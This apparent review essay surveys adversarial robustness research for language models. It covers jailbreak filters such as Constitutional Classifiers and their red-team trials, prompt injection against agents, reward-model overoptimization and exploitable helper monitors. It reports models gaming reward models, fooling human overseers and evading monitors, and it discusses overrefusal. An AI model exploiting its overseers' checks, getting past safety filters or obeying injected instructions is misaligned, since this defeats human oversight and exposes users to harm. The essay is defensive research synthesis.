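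The Microsoft team also asked for a public catalog of attacks on machine learning, like the one security teams use for ordinary hacking. MITRE, a GARD participant, now has such a catalog, called ATLAS, which supplied most of the cases Raff and colleagues reviewed. The taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST gives companies and regulators common terms for the attacks. No one seems to have measured whether the toolkits, the catalog or the taxonomy reduced the number of successful attacks.

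Some defenses help even when attackers can bypass them. Qi and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which one such defense made an image classifier much better at handling common image corruptions. This is a safety benefit because imperfect camera images are far more common than attacks.

Adaptive testing directly affected what Gmail adopted. Nasr and colleagues tested a retrained Magika against an attacker who knew about the retraining, and this led them to keep looking for a defense. Retraining had looked easy and effective in a simpler test, and a team that ran only that test might have stopped there.

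## Did the research help protect language models?

The work on images gave language-model developers some researchers experienced in attacking models and better ways to test a defense, but few defenses they could use. The best-documented protection against jailbreaks comes from separate filters that read a conversation and stop it when it becomes dangerous. These filters have made some models much harder to misuse, although expert testers still get past them.

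### What changed from images to language models

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that attacks on language models are harder to define, prevent and measure than attacks on image classifiers. They fear that another decade of research could pass without meaningful progress. Two of the four authors, Rando and Carlini, work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

A computer can check whether an image classifier gave the wrong label, but nobody has a formal definition of a harmful answer from a language model, and people without expertise struggle to tell whether instructions for a weapon would really work. Researchers therefore usually use another language model, called the judge, to score the answers. Many judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success for the attacker, which makes attacks look more effective than they are.

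A judge can also make a defense look stronger than it is. Suppose the judge misses 20% of harmful answers, and the defense is a filter built on a similar model that misses the same ones. The filter blocks every harmful answer the judge would have detected, so the measured attack success rate is 0%, even though a fifth of the harmful answers get through.

A model that refuses every request would score as perfectly safe on any of these measures, so testers also have to check that it is still useful. For an image classifier, measuring accuracy on unaltered images was enough, but people use language models for so many purposes that no single test covers them all.

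Attacks on language models also have no natural equivalent of the perturbation budget. Image researchers needed one because a large enough change to a picture can change the right answer. Instructions for a weapon are harmful whatever the user typed, so researchers usually let the attacker type anything.

Text also makes attacks harder to automate. An attack on an image follows the gradient in small steps, but text consists of tokens (words or pieces of words), with nothing halfway between them. Rando and colleagues write that automated searches over text are very inefficient and that human experts still find the best attacks. This slows attackers down, but it also hurts defenders, who can't train against the worst attack or measure its effect if they can't find it. Failed attacks are therefore even weaker evidence of robustness for language models than they were for images, where gradient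 masking already made them unreliable.

Outsiders can use many leading models only through the developer's service, and developers often change these models without announcing it, so a researcher who repeats an experiment a month later may be testing a different system. Rando and colleagues accept that showing a real danger can be valuable even when nobody can measure it precisely, but for scientific progress they recommend narrow problems with formal definitions, like the one the pixel budget provided.

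### Could text be easier to defend?

After the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a questioner suggested that text might be easier to defend because it offers fewer dimensions to attack. Carlini agreed that this might make things "a lot easier". An image classifier can take a million continuous values as input, while a text might have a thousand words, each chosen from about 100,000 possible tokens.

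Having fewer input values leaves less room for tiny changes to add up, as they did in the linear classifier, but this helps only if something limits the attacker's changes. The usual limit for CIFAR-10 allows at most 17 settings for each of a picture's 3,072 values, or about 10³⁷⁸⁰ versions of the picture. An attacker who can freely choose 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts. Carlini's main concern, however, was testing, which he thought would be much harder for text than for images.

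Language models may also be easier to protect than image classifiers because they never need to produce some outputs, such as instructions for making a nerve agent. A classifier needs all of its labels, since it must still output "guacamole" for a picture of guacamole. Rando and colleagues reply that the same knowledge can take so many forms that it is hard to define what a model must never reveal, or to check that it doesn't.

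Still, a blanket ban is more practical for some subjects than others. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests AI systems, suggests that misuse may be easier to prevent where a subject has few legitimate uses. A developer can block most detailed questions about nerve agents and inconvenience few customers, but it can't do the same for software vulnerabilities, because the people who fix them ask many of the same questions as the people who exploit them.

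### What carried over from the image work

The clearest link is the people. Carlini and Florian Tramèr, who helped break many of the image defenses, wrote *Position* with Rando and Zhang.

Adaptive testing also carried over to language models. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, told their testers how the defense worked and let most of them try again after seeing which answers had counted as successes. The connection to the image work is documented in the paper on the next version of that defense, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, where Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) cite the 2019 testing guide by Carlini and colleagues when they warn that attackers usually find ways around defenses that once worked. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reported that adaptive testing had defeated most of the published language-model defenses it covered.

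Developers still use looser forms of adversarial training on language models. They train models on attacks that have already worked, or disturb the values inside the model during training instead of changing its input. Rando and colleagues describe both as adversarial training, so this link is documented too. The image version was more systematic because it searched for the worst change within a stated limit, while training on text mostly covers known attacks.

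Other current defenses detect suspicious inputs or randomly alter inputs before the model reads them. Both resemble image defenses that failed, and Rando and colleagues draw the comparison as a warning. It is unclear whether developers took these ideas from the image work or came up with them independently. Some researchers try to recognize harmful requests from the model's internal activity, and Carlini and Wagner had defeated similar image detectors in 2017.

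The limit on how much an attacker may change an image's pixels did not carry over to language models, which also rules out the usual certified defenses. Those defenses rely on a proof, which requires precise definitions of what the attacker may change and what counts as a failure. Developers have neither definition for jailbreaks.

### How Constitutional Classifiers work

Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic wanted to stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They focused on universal jailbreaks, which work on the vast majority of dangerous questions in a subject. They reasoned that an amateur would need reliable, detailed answers to many questions in a row, so an occasional dangerous answer would help much less.

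The defense consists of two extra language models that act as filters. Anthropic trains them in four steps:

1. People write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Explaining high-school chemistry is permitted, for example, and explaining how to acquire restricted chemicals is forbidden.
2. A language model with no training to refuse harmful requests writes questions and answers for every category on the list.
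3. Other software translates and rephrases these examples and rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks. A language model also invents new attacks from descriptions of old ones.
4. The filters learn to separate the forbidden examples from the permitted ones. The training also includes harmless material from contractors, to reduce false alarms.

The third step works roughly like the inner attack in adversarial training, but uses a language model instead of the gradient. Sharma and colleagues credit earlier work on automated red-teaming (attacking a system with permission in order to test it), so a direct link to the image method is not documented.

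One filter reads the user's message, and the other reads the answer as the model writes it. After every token, the second filter estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. Since one high estimate is enough to stop the answer, the later part of training scores the filter on its highest estimate so far. If the filter gives 0.1, 0.8 and 0.2 for three tokens in a row, training treats the third estimate as 0.8. This penalizes even a brief false alarm, so the filter learns to give high estimates only when it is confident.

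The written rules make the filters easy to update. If a new danger appears, Anthropic can add a category, generate new examples and retrain.

### The prototype and the improved filters

Anthropic first tested a prototype that favored safety over convenience. It invited 405 people to attack the prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively participated, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417 hours).

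The participants had to get answers to ten forbidden questions. An answer counted if it scored at least half as much for harmful detail as an unprotected model's answer. None of the 113 reports they submitted succeeded on all ten questions, though nine succeeded on more than six. When an answer had to be as detailed as the unprotected model's, the best participant got answers to six questions across all his reports.

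One report at first appeared to have answered everything because a programming error let participants see up to 128 more tokens after the filter flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues also think the most successful participants mostly exploited weaknesses in the automatic grading, so some of the answers graded as successful may have been of little practical use.

To see what each part of the defense contributed, the researchers replayed a random 10% of the participants' attempts against different versions of the model:

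| Protection | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| None | about 16% |
| Ordinary safety training | about 14% |
| Safety training and the input filter | 2% |
| Safety training and both filters | 0.5% |

Few attempts worked even on the unprotected model, probably because participants had changed the questions to get them past the filters. The comparison still shows that the filters provided most of the protection. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service, so the company could not have sold it.

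The researchers then built filters that needed less computing power and covered only chemical weapons. They trained these on more examples of permitted content and chose better thresholds. They tested the filters with thousands of computer-generated jailbreak attempts, including some of a kind the filters had not seen in training. Claude blocked 14% of the attempts without the filters and over 95% with them.

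On 5,000 real conversations, the filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals. The increase was not statistically significant, though it was more noticeable for chemistry questions. The filters added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

The 95% figure has the same weakness as a score from a fixed set of image attacks. The attempts were not adapted to the filters' responses, so the result gives little indication of how long a determined person would need to find an attack that works.

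### The public trial

Anthropic gathered better evidence on this in February 2025, when it let anyone attack a protected model for a week. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Their goal was to get the model to give detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons.

Nobody got the model to answer all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two days. Anthropic judged that one had a universal jailbreak and another had a borderline case. The other two participants' methods did not meet its definition of universal. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

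The trial therefore showed that the filters could not stop every attack. It also showed that a universal jailbreak was hard to find, since only about 1% of participants got answers to all the questions, even under favorable conditions. Participants learned from an automatic grader when an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week so that participants could keep working on the same target.

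Other conditions favored the defense. The trial lasted a week, while a serious attacker could spend months on the problem, and the largest advertised prize was $20,000.

### The 2026 successor

Cunningham and colleagues, also at Anthropic, found that the two filters could miss content that was recognizably harmful only when the question and answer were read together. They replaced the two filters with a single one that checks the answer in the context of the question. The new filter roughly halved the rate of serious failures but cost 50% more to run.

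To save compute, they added a lightweight first check that sends only suspicious conversations to the main filter. Many false alarms are acceptable at this stage because the first check does not refuse anything itself. In the final version, this check is a linear probe, which multiplies the values inside Claude by a set of learned weights and adds up the results. Claude computes these values anyway to write its answer, so the probe adds almost no computation.

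The probe averages its scores over neighboring tokens, so one odd word does not trigger it. It passes on about 5.5% of conversations. For these, the system combines both scores:

$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{filter}}$$

The probe and the filter work better together than either does alone. They tend to make different mistakes, probably because the filter checks only the text, while the probe measures how Claude processes it.

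Paid testers attacked each version. A failure counted as serious if one attack got answers to more than five of the eight questions and each of those answers scored at least half as high as an unprotected model's.

| Version | Serious failures | Attempts | Failures per million attempts | Cost relative to the two-filter design | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate filters | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 100% | 0.073% |
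| One filter that reads question and answer | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cheap filter first | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Probe first (final version) | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The reduction in compute is large and well documented, but the refusal rate improved less than the headline comparison suggests. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025. However, their updated version of the two-filter design had a rate of only 0.073%.

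There is only weak evidence that the final version is also the most robust. At the two-filter design's failure rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 serious failures on average, with a 12% chance of one or none. The three newer versions together had 8 failures in 993,000 attempts, less than half the old rate, which is better evidence that the new approach helps. However, the rates are not strictly comparable because the questions and payment rules also changed between tests.

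Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final version, far fewer than on the 2025 prototype, and did not find an attack that got the model to answer all eight questions. They had not found one for the previous version either, but experts from outside the paid program then found universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and substantial effort.

### Do larger models or more reasoning help?

Larger filters caught more attacks when Sharma and colleagues trained filters of five sizes on the same amount of data and set them all to the same rate of false alarms. Among filters that read the user's message, the larger ones also lost less of their accuracy on unfamiliar attacks. More training data helped as well.

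However, more capable models are not necessarily better protected. The AI Security Institute compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. The correlation was very weak (R² = 0.097), with differences in capability accounting for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. A capable model may even be easier to attack if the filter monitoring it is much less capable. The institute concludes that robustness depends mostly on how much effort the developer puts into defending the model.

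These results are compatible because Sharma's group trained its filters specifically to recognize attacks. Larger models seem to learn that task more easily, but they still need the training.

The effect of reasoning time is harder to isolate. The institute lists OpenAI's Deliberative Alignment, which trains a model to reason about its safety rules before it answers, among the reasons that some systems became harder to jailbreak. But companies also added monitoring and faster repairs in the same period.

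### How much effort it takes to defeat the safeguards

The AI Security Institute has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), which covers two years of testing.

In two of these tests, the institute attacked protections against biological misuse on leading systems released six months apart. An expert got past the first system's protections in 10 minutes using an already public weakness. The second system took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak. The institute expects a novice would need far longer.

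Two systems are too few to establish a trend, and biological misuse is one of the best-defended subjects. The institute found that simple, widely known jailbreaks still worked on other recent models, and that even a well-protected model was often much easier to attack on other subjects. Models whose weights anyone can download are especially hard to protect, because users can disable the filters and the developer can't repair copies it no longer controls.

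In a later cybersecurity test, the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to the news site The Decoder. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had flagged. This test and the one with the seven-hour result covered different systems and subjects, so the shorter time does not mean that protection had become weaker.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, estimates how many dollars it would cost to find an attack that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a given subject. To produce the estimates, FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand automatically assembled attacks on four leading models.

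| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all subjects, $24 for cybersecurity alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | none found, probably over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none found, probably over $14,000 |

As with robust accuracy, a better attack can only make these results worse. The estimates assume an attacker with little skill who uses FAR.AI's software. For some models, an expert could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI also held back some of its attacks, so breaking the two strongest models may cost less than $14,000.

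The difference between the models is still informative, because FAR.AI attacked all four in the same way. Other companies already use defenses against every weakness FAR.AI found, so the weaker models could have been defended without a scientific breakthrough.

### From eliminating attacks to raising their cost

Image researchers wanted a model that no attack could fool as long as changes to the image stayed within a set limit. Developers of language models increasingly have the more modest goal of making attacks harder, detecting them and fixing the weakness quickly.

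Both systems in the institute's biological tests had a universal jailbreak, so they did equally badly by the older standard, a yes-or-no test of whether a system can be broken. The newer standard shows partial progress that this test misses, because it measures how much effort an attack takes, and by that measure the second system did about 40 times better.

Progress also looks better because the newer standard lets defenders use more kinds of protection. The usual image benchmark gave attackers full access to the model and unlimited attempts. A company that runs its own model can hide the filters, watch for suspicious activity and ban users. Participants in Anthropic's public trial had an average of almost 900 chats each. On a real service, a user who kept setting off the filters might be banned long before finding a jailbreak. Anthropic says it could also investigate such users and retrain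 the filters on what they had found.

Partial protection can be worth a lot if the attacker needs many correct answers. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which each step of a complex process has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer. If ten steps all needed one, the chance of getting every answer would be

$$0.6^{10} \approx 0.6\%$$

The calculation assumes the steps are independent. A universal jailbreak violates that assumption because, once it works on one question, it will probably work on the next. That is why Anthropic concentrates on this kind of attack.

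The new goal is closer to how companies handle other security problems, and it is reasonable for a service that can watch its users. But the achievements so far are modest in absolute terms. Seven hours is less than one working day for an expert, and a well-funded group could easily afford $14,000. Finding a jailbreak may be expensive, but if its finder publishes it, everyone else can use it almost for free, so the defense depends on fixing the flaw quickly.

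Fixes also need testing. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's protections after the institute got past them, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking how well the final version worked.

Rando and colleagues object more generally that secret filters and complicated systems may protect users but also keep outsiders from testing the defense rigorously. They write that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but that worst-case security has barely improved. The institute's results partly counter the last claim, because its experts were looking for the most damaging kind of jailbreak and needed much longer to find one, though they still succeeded every time.

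The industry is starting to rate jailbreaks by severity. The Frontier Model Forum, whose founders include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has drafted a common rating system, described in Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. It gives a jailbreak zero to three points on each of four scales: how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of cyberattack it allows, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. The first scale counts most. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere scores zero on it, however easily it gets past the model's protections. The forum was still collecting comments on the draft and advised against relying on it yet.

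### Prompt injection

These methods are less suited to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page or an email. The agent may then follow the attacker's instructions instead of its user's.

A successful prompt injection is often easier to define than a successful jailbreak, because testers can check, for example, whether the agent sent an email it shouldn't have. Rando and colleagues still find that prompt injection has the same six difficulties as jailbreaks, including unlimited inputs, weak automated attacks and a lack of principled defenses. Developers mostly train their models against attacks they already know. The version of *Position* published at a leading machine learning conference in 2026 kept this assessment.

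Anthropic's filters screen for dangerous knowledge, but a hijacked agent may do something that would be harmless in another context. For example, sending a file to a thief can look almost the same as sending it to a colleague. A filter would have to determine whether the user wanted the action, which it can't do from the topic of the conversation alone.

Banning users is also less effective, because the flagged account usually belongs to the victim. The attacker may not need an account on the service, only a web page that the agent will visit. A company might still catch the attacker if he tests the attack on its system first, but not if he develops it on another model and it transfers.

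Testing an agent takes a lot of work because it requires a realistic environment, with tools for the agent to use and ordinary tasks to complete. Rando and colleagues point to newer test environments that precisely measure both the attacker's success and the agent's usefulness. These are still simulations, and adding tasks is laborious, but testers could use them to report how many hours or dollars it takes to hijack an agent, as the AI Security Institute and FAR.AI do for jailbreaks.

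## How could more robust models reduce risk from advanced AI?

More robust models could reduce the risk from advanced AI in three main ways. A powerful system would be less likely to win undeserved approval from the models that train and check it. Criminals and terrorists would find it harder to get dangerous help from AI. And a system that people trust with important decisions would be less likely to fail disastrously on a rare input.

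### Models that train and check other models

Many plans for making advanced AI safe rely on helper systems, which are models that train, check or oversee another model. The best-known helper is the reward model. People compare pairs of answers, and the reward model learns to predict which answer they would prefer. Developers then train the main model to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

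Every reward model gives some bad answers high scores. Training the main model reinforces whatever scores well, so it also searches for these errors, much as projected gradient descent searches for a change that raises an image classifier's loss. This can happen even if nobody intends an attack and the main model has no information that a reward model exists. If the search succeeds, the main model learns to exploit the errors instead of doing what people wanted.

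FAR.AI's 2023 essay, *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, argues that most proposals for aligning advanced AI have this problem to some degree. It rates five types of proposal by how able the main system would be to exploit the helper and how strong its incentive would be:

| Proposal | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train against a reward model | Medium | High | High |
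| Scalable oversight (AI systems help people judge work that is too hard for them, for example by debating) | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation (the model copies human demonstrations) | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Iterated distillation and amplification (copies of an imitating model work together, and a new model learns to match the group) | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools (a helper only inspects the model) | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

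The ratings are subjective, but they follow from how each proposal affects training. In the first two proposals, the helper's output is the training signal, so the main system learns partly to fool the helper. A model that imitates people only has to match their examples. An auditing tool gives no training signal, but if developers keep adjusting a model until it passes, they create some pressure to fool the tool.

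The safer proposals are more limited. Imitation produces a model about as capable as the people it copies, and an audit can reveal that a model is dangerous but can't make it safe. Most of the proposals for guiding systems beyond human ability need robust helper models.

### How far can one optimize against a reward model?

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the damage from optimizing a language model too far against a reward model. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of tests they needed, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90% of these comparisons to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against a small reward model and scored the results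 with the large one.

The large model's score, which counts as the true score here, first rose and then fell. The simplest way to optimize is to generate n answers and keep the one that the small reward model scores highest. For this method, the true score followed the formula

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\ln n - \tfrac{n-1}{n}}$$

Here d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's usual ones. The constant α describes how quickly the true score rises at first, and β describes how quickly the reward model's errors reduce that gain. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance.

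If α were 1 and β were 0.3, to use made-up values, the true score would peak at 0.83 when the reward model chooses from 43 answers. It would fall to 0.66 with 1,000 answers and 0.16 with 60,000, so searching through more than 43 answers would lead to a worse choice. Gao and his co-authors chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then accurately predicted the results for up to 60,000.

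Reinforcement learning, the usual way to train against a reward model, gave a similar curve:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Larger reward models had a smaller β, which Gao and colleagues interpret as a smooth improvement in robustness. Training the reward model on more comparisons also helped, although fewer than about 2,000 were nearly useless. A common safeguard, which penalizes the main model for moving too far from its starting point, worked no better than stopping the training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

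The experiment probably understates the problem in some respects. People sometimes prefer an answer that only looks good, but the experiment couldn't measure this because it used another model in place of people. The language models were also too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. Gao and colleagues expect that more capable systems may be able to do so, and that the paper's formulas might then fail.

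Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and train the main model directly on human comparisons, but this does not remove the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the true score. Correcting for answer length, a feature that models often exploit, did not help and may have made things worse.

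### Can people correct the errors in time?

Developers can collect new human comparisons during training and update the reward model, which then has to be right only about the answers the main model currently gives. On this view, a fragile reward model makes training more expensive, because people have to label more answers, but it doesn't make training fail. Companies also have a commercial reason to fix the reward model's errors, since a chatbot that exploits them is a bad product.

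The formula for reinforcement learning partly supports this objection. If developers split the training into k equal rounds and update the reward model before each one, Gao and colleagues calculate that the final score becomes

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d + \beta \ln k)$$

This is k times the score from a single round of length d/k. With ten rounds, training could go ten times as far before the true score began to fall, and its peak would be ten times as high. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round, which nobody had tested. Gao and colleagues expect the calculation to fail when there are many short rounds.

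FAR.AI's essay replies that the main system may find errors faster than people can correct them. It may also learn to fool people. In one experiment, a robot hand meant to grasp a ball learned only to look as if it were grasping it. Scalable oversight is meant to help people notice such tricks, but it relies on more helper models, which could also have exploitable errors.

How much human work this takes depends on what a reward model learns from each correction. If one correction teaches it to recognize a whole class of bad answers, a modest number of corrections may be enough. If people have to correct most errors one by one, the reward model saves little work compared with having them rate the main model's answers themselves. Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how over-optimization changes with the amount of data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026)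 still calls their study its closest precedent and points out the same gap.

The objection is therefore convincing for a chatbot whose answers people can judge, and developers have trained useful chatbots this way for years. It is much less convincing for a system whose work is too hard for people to check, because nobody could supply the corrections.

### Proxies for human values

In their series *Pragmatic AI Safety*, Dan Hendrycks and Woodside apply the same reasoning to a more distant case. One AI system might use a model that scores how good outcomes are, as a proxy for human values, while another system tries to get the highest possible score. If the proxy has exploitable errors, the second system could get a high score by bringing about something people would hate. If those errors are hard enough to exploit, bringing about good outcomes may be an easier way to get a high score.

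Hendrycks and Woodside also defend continued work on images, where attacks are already much stronger than on text. They argue that attacks of every kind will get stronger as AI systems get more intelligent, so image attacks may be the best available preview of what a powerful optimizer could do. But they also list a serious criticism of this argument: little knowledge seems to have passed between robustness research on images and on text.

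They write that it should be safe to optimize a fully robust proxy, but this is true only if the proxy also measures the right thing. A reward model that predicted human ratings perfectly, even under attack, would still reward an answer that deceives its raters.

### Would robustness arrive before it is needed?

Researchers at FAR.AI estimated when the field would solve robustness relative to the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to remake the economy. They set a fairly low standard, counting the problem as solved if attackers could not practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe, even if someone could still trick a system into giving up 10% more in a trade.

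| When robustness is solved | Probability | Why it might happen |
|---|---|---|
| Before transformative AI | 20% | A new insight, or steady progress as AI improves |
| After transformative AI | 45% | Much more money for research, and AI systems that do some of it |
| Never | 35% | Attacks keep improving as fast as defenses |

The middle estimate relies partly on the history of cryptography. For decades, experts broke one cipher after another, including a standard from 1975 that fell in 1999. Its successor, adopted in 2001, has survived intense study. Robustness might develop similarly, with defenders losing for a long time before they find a method that holds.

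By these estimates, there is an 80% chance that helper systems will still be exploitable when developers use them to align the first transformative AI. A later solution would protect later systems but could not correct that first one. Extra robustness research would be most valuable if it produced a solution before developers align the first system, but limited progress in the previous decade gives little reason to expect this. The numbers are personal judgments from 2023, not calculations, so the order of events matters more than the exact percentages.

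### Keeping dangerous help from criminals

Aidan O'Gara proposed robustness research as a protection against catastrophic misuse. A future model might give a small group of amateurs the expert advice they need to make a biological weapon. If the model and the filters that monitor it were harder to fool, fewer attackers would get that advice.

Ryan Greenblatt replied in Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* that a company could prevent most such misuse with models no more robust than those of the time, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. (Redwood is an AI safety research group.) His plan for biology has several parts:

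- The company removes sensitive biology from the training data of its main model.
- It offers a separate biology model at a higher price, perhaps five times as much, and only to customers who prove their identity, for example with a passport.
- Several different monitoring models look for questions about weapons and for attempted jailbreaks. Some see only the question or only the answer, and others see a paraphrase, so one trick is unlikely to fool them all.
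- Human experts read the conversations that look most suspicious. If they find evidence of an attempt to build a weapon, the company bans the customer permanently and informs the FBI.

The plan works because an attacker needs many answers and the company has to catch him only once. In Greenblatt's example, people can afford to read the most suspicious 0.1% of conversations, an attacker needs 100 answers, and the monitors flag each of his questions with a probability of just 5%. The chance of catching him before he finishes is

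$$1 - 0.95^{100} \approx 99.4\%$$

This figure is based on the assumption that each question has an independent chance of being flagged. Suppose that half of all attackers have a trick that always gets past the monitors, while the monitors flag 10% of the questions from the other half. The average is still 5%, but the company catches only about half of the attackers. Greenblatt hopes that bans will prevent this, since an attacker can't perfect a trick by trial and error if his first failures get him banned. An attacker could still practice on a copy of the system built from open models, so Greenblatt wants expert testers to try that before release.

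The number of answers an attacker needs matters just as much. If ten were enough, monitors with a 5% chance of flagging each dangerous question would catch only 40% of attackers. To catch 99%, they would have to flag about 37% of those questions, and more robust monitors would be much more valuable. Greenblatt thinks a handful of good answers would probably not help much with a biological weapon, but he says he is no expert on biosecurity and calls this a possible crux.

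Many attackers would also be a problem. If 200 people each had a 0.6% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be roughly 70%. Greenblatt proposes that the company close the service or strengthen its checks once the FBI has more than three open investigations into its customers.

Cybercrime needs different rules because honest programmers use the same knowledge. Greenblatt accepts far more failures in this area. He reasons that thousands of people already hack for a living, so a model mainly makes hacking cheaper. By his estimate, the company might keep the damage below $100 million just by stopping criminals from making more than about 100,000 queries. This assumes that the model isn't far better at hacking than people are. If it were, 100,000 queries would be far too many to allow.

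O'Gara and Greenblatt disagree less than it first appears. Greenblatt's plan still depends on automated monitors, because people can't read everything. If a customer asks 300 questions a month and a reader needs 15 seconds for each, checking them all at $10 an hour costs $12.50 a month per customer. More robust monitors would let the company pay for fewer readers or catch more attackers. Greenblatt agrees that they would help considerably and doubts only that his plan needs them.

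The filters and monitoring that some companies now use resemble parts of this plan. Anthropic's public trial did not test the part Greenblatt relies on most, because participants could keep attacking all week without losing access. Neither approach protects a model whose weights anyone can download.

More robust models could reduce misuse of a company's own service, but the company can also check passports, have people review conversations and ban users. These measures don't require a scientific advance, though they make the service less private and less convenient. The case for robustness is strongest where a few answers could do great harm or where the company can't identify its users.

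### Avoiding rare but catastrophic failures

A system can also fail disastrously without an attacker, on an input so rare that ordinary testing misses it. Adversarial training might prevent this if people keep searching for such inputs and developers train the model on them.

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tried this at Redwood Research in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, using injuries to fictional characters as a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe. A language model read three sentences of a story and wrote the next one, which was never supposed to say that a character was injured. A second model, the classifier, estimated the probability that a sentence described an injury, and the system discarded any sentence whose probability was above a set threshold.

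The researchers first trained the classifier on about 166,000 examples based on fan fiction. They then improved it in three rounds. In the first, contractors wrote descriptions of injuries that the classifier missed. In the second, GPT-3 paraphrased these to produce thousands more. In the third, the contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier and suggested replacements that would lower its estimate of the probability of injury.

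The researchers set the final threshold at about 0.2%, so the system discarded a sentence if the classifier estimated even that small a chance of an injury. It threw away about a quarter of the harmless sentences, but human judges liked the remaining ones about as much as the unfiltered ones. This was possible because a story can continue in many ways. A system that has to give one particular answer could not use such a strict threshold.

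| Test | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Time for a contractor to find a missed injury, with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Time without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Injuries missed in a random sample of 2,447 | 2 | 2 |

The training made the classifier about twice as hard to attack, but an attack still took only 26 minutes. The training had no visible effect on ordinary failures, though the random sample was a weak test of this because the classifier missed so few injuries even before the extra training. With two misses in 2,447, the true rate could be from about 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 1,000.

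Random testing needs a lot of data to answer such questions. To show with 95% confidence that the classifier misses fewer than one injury in a million, the researchers would have to test it on about 3 million injuries without a miss. Injuries made up 2.4% of their random sample, so people would have to label more than 120 million sentences to find that many. This is a good reason to use adversaries to measure reliability, even if training against them achieves little.

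Ziegler and colleagues first reported that the remaining failures were milder. Before the extra training, the worst example in a small sample mentioned a character who had lost a hand. Afterward, the worst only implied that someone's father had died earlier. But the researchers could still construct much cruder failures, because they knew tricks that the contractors did not.

Redwood later judged the project more harshly, saying it had fallen well short of its original aim, which was a system that never produced text describing an injury, as far as anyone could tell. One Redwood researcher took about 40 minutes to write a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies, and the classifier rated it only 0.1% likely to describe an injury. Poor training choices could also explain the result, so Redwood did not conclude that the method can't work.

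The classifier had only 304 million parameters, and a current model would surely understand the stories better. Ziegler and colleagues expected larger models to do much better but still have the same kind of problem. The experiment mainly shows that adversarial training removes the failures that testers know how to find, but a real catastrophe might come from a failure they didn't think to look for.

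### Do more capable systems become robust by themselves?

All three routes would need less research if more capable AI systems were automatically more robust. The board game Go is a good test of this because the best programs play far better than any person and learn by playing against opponents that try to beat them. Becoming harder to beat also doesn't make a program worse at Go, whereas an image classifier usually loses some accuracy when it becomes more robust.

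In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent to beat KataGo, the leading open-source Go program at the time. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman strength. It won by steering the game into positions where KataGo made serious mistakes, even though it did not play Go well. Strong human players learned to use the same strategy without a computer's help.

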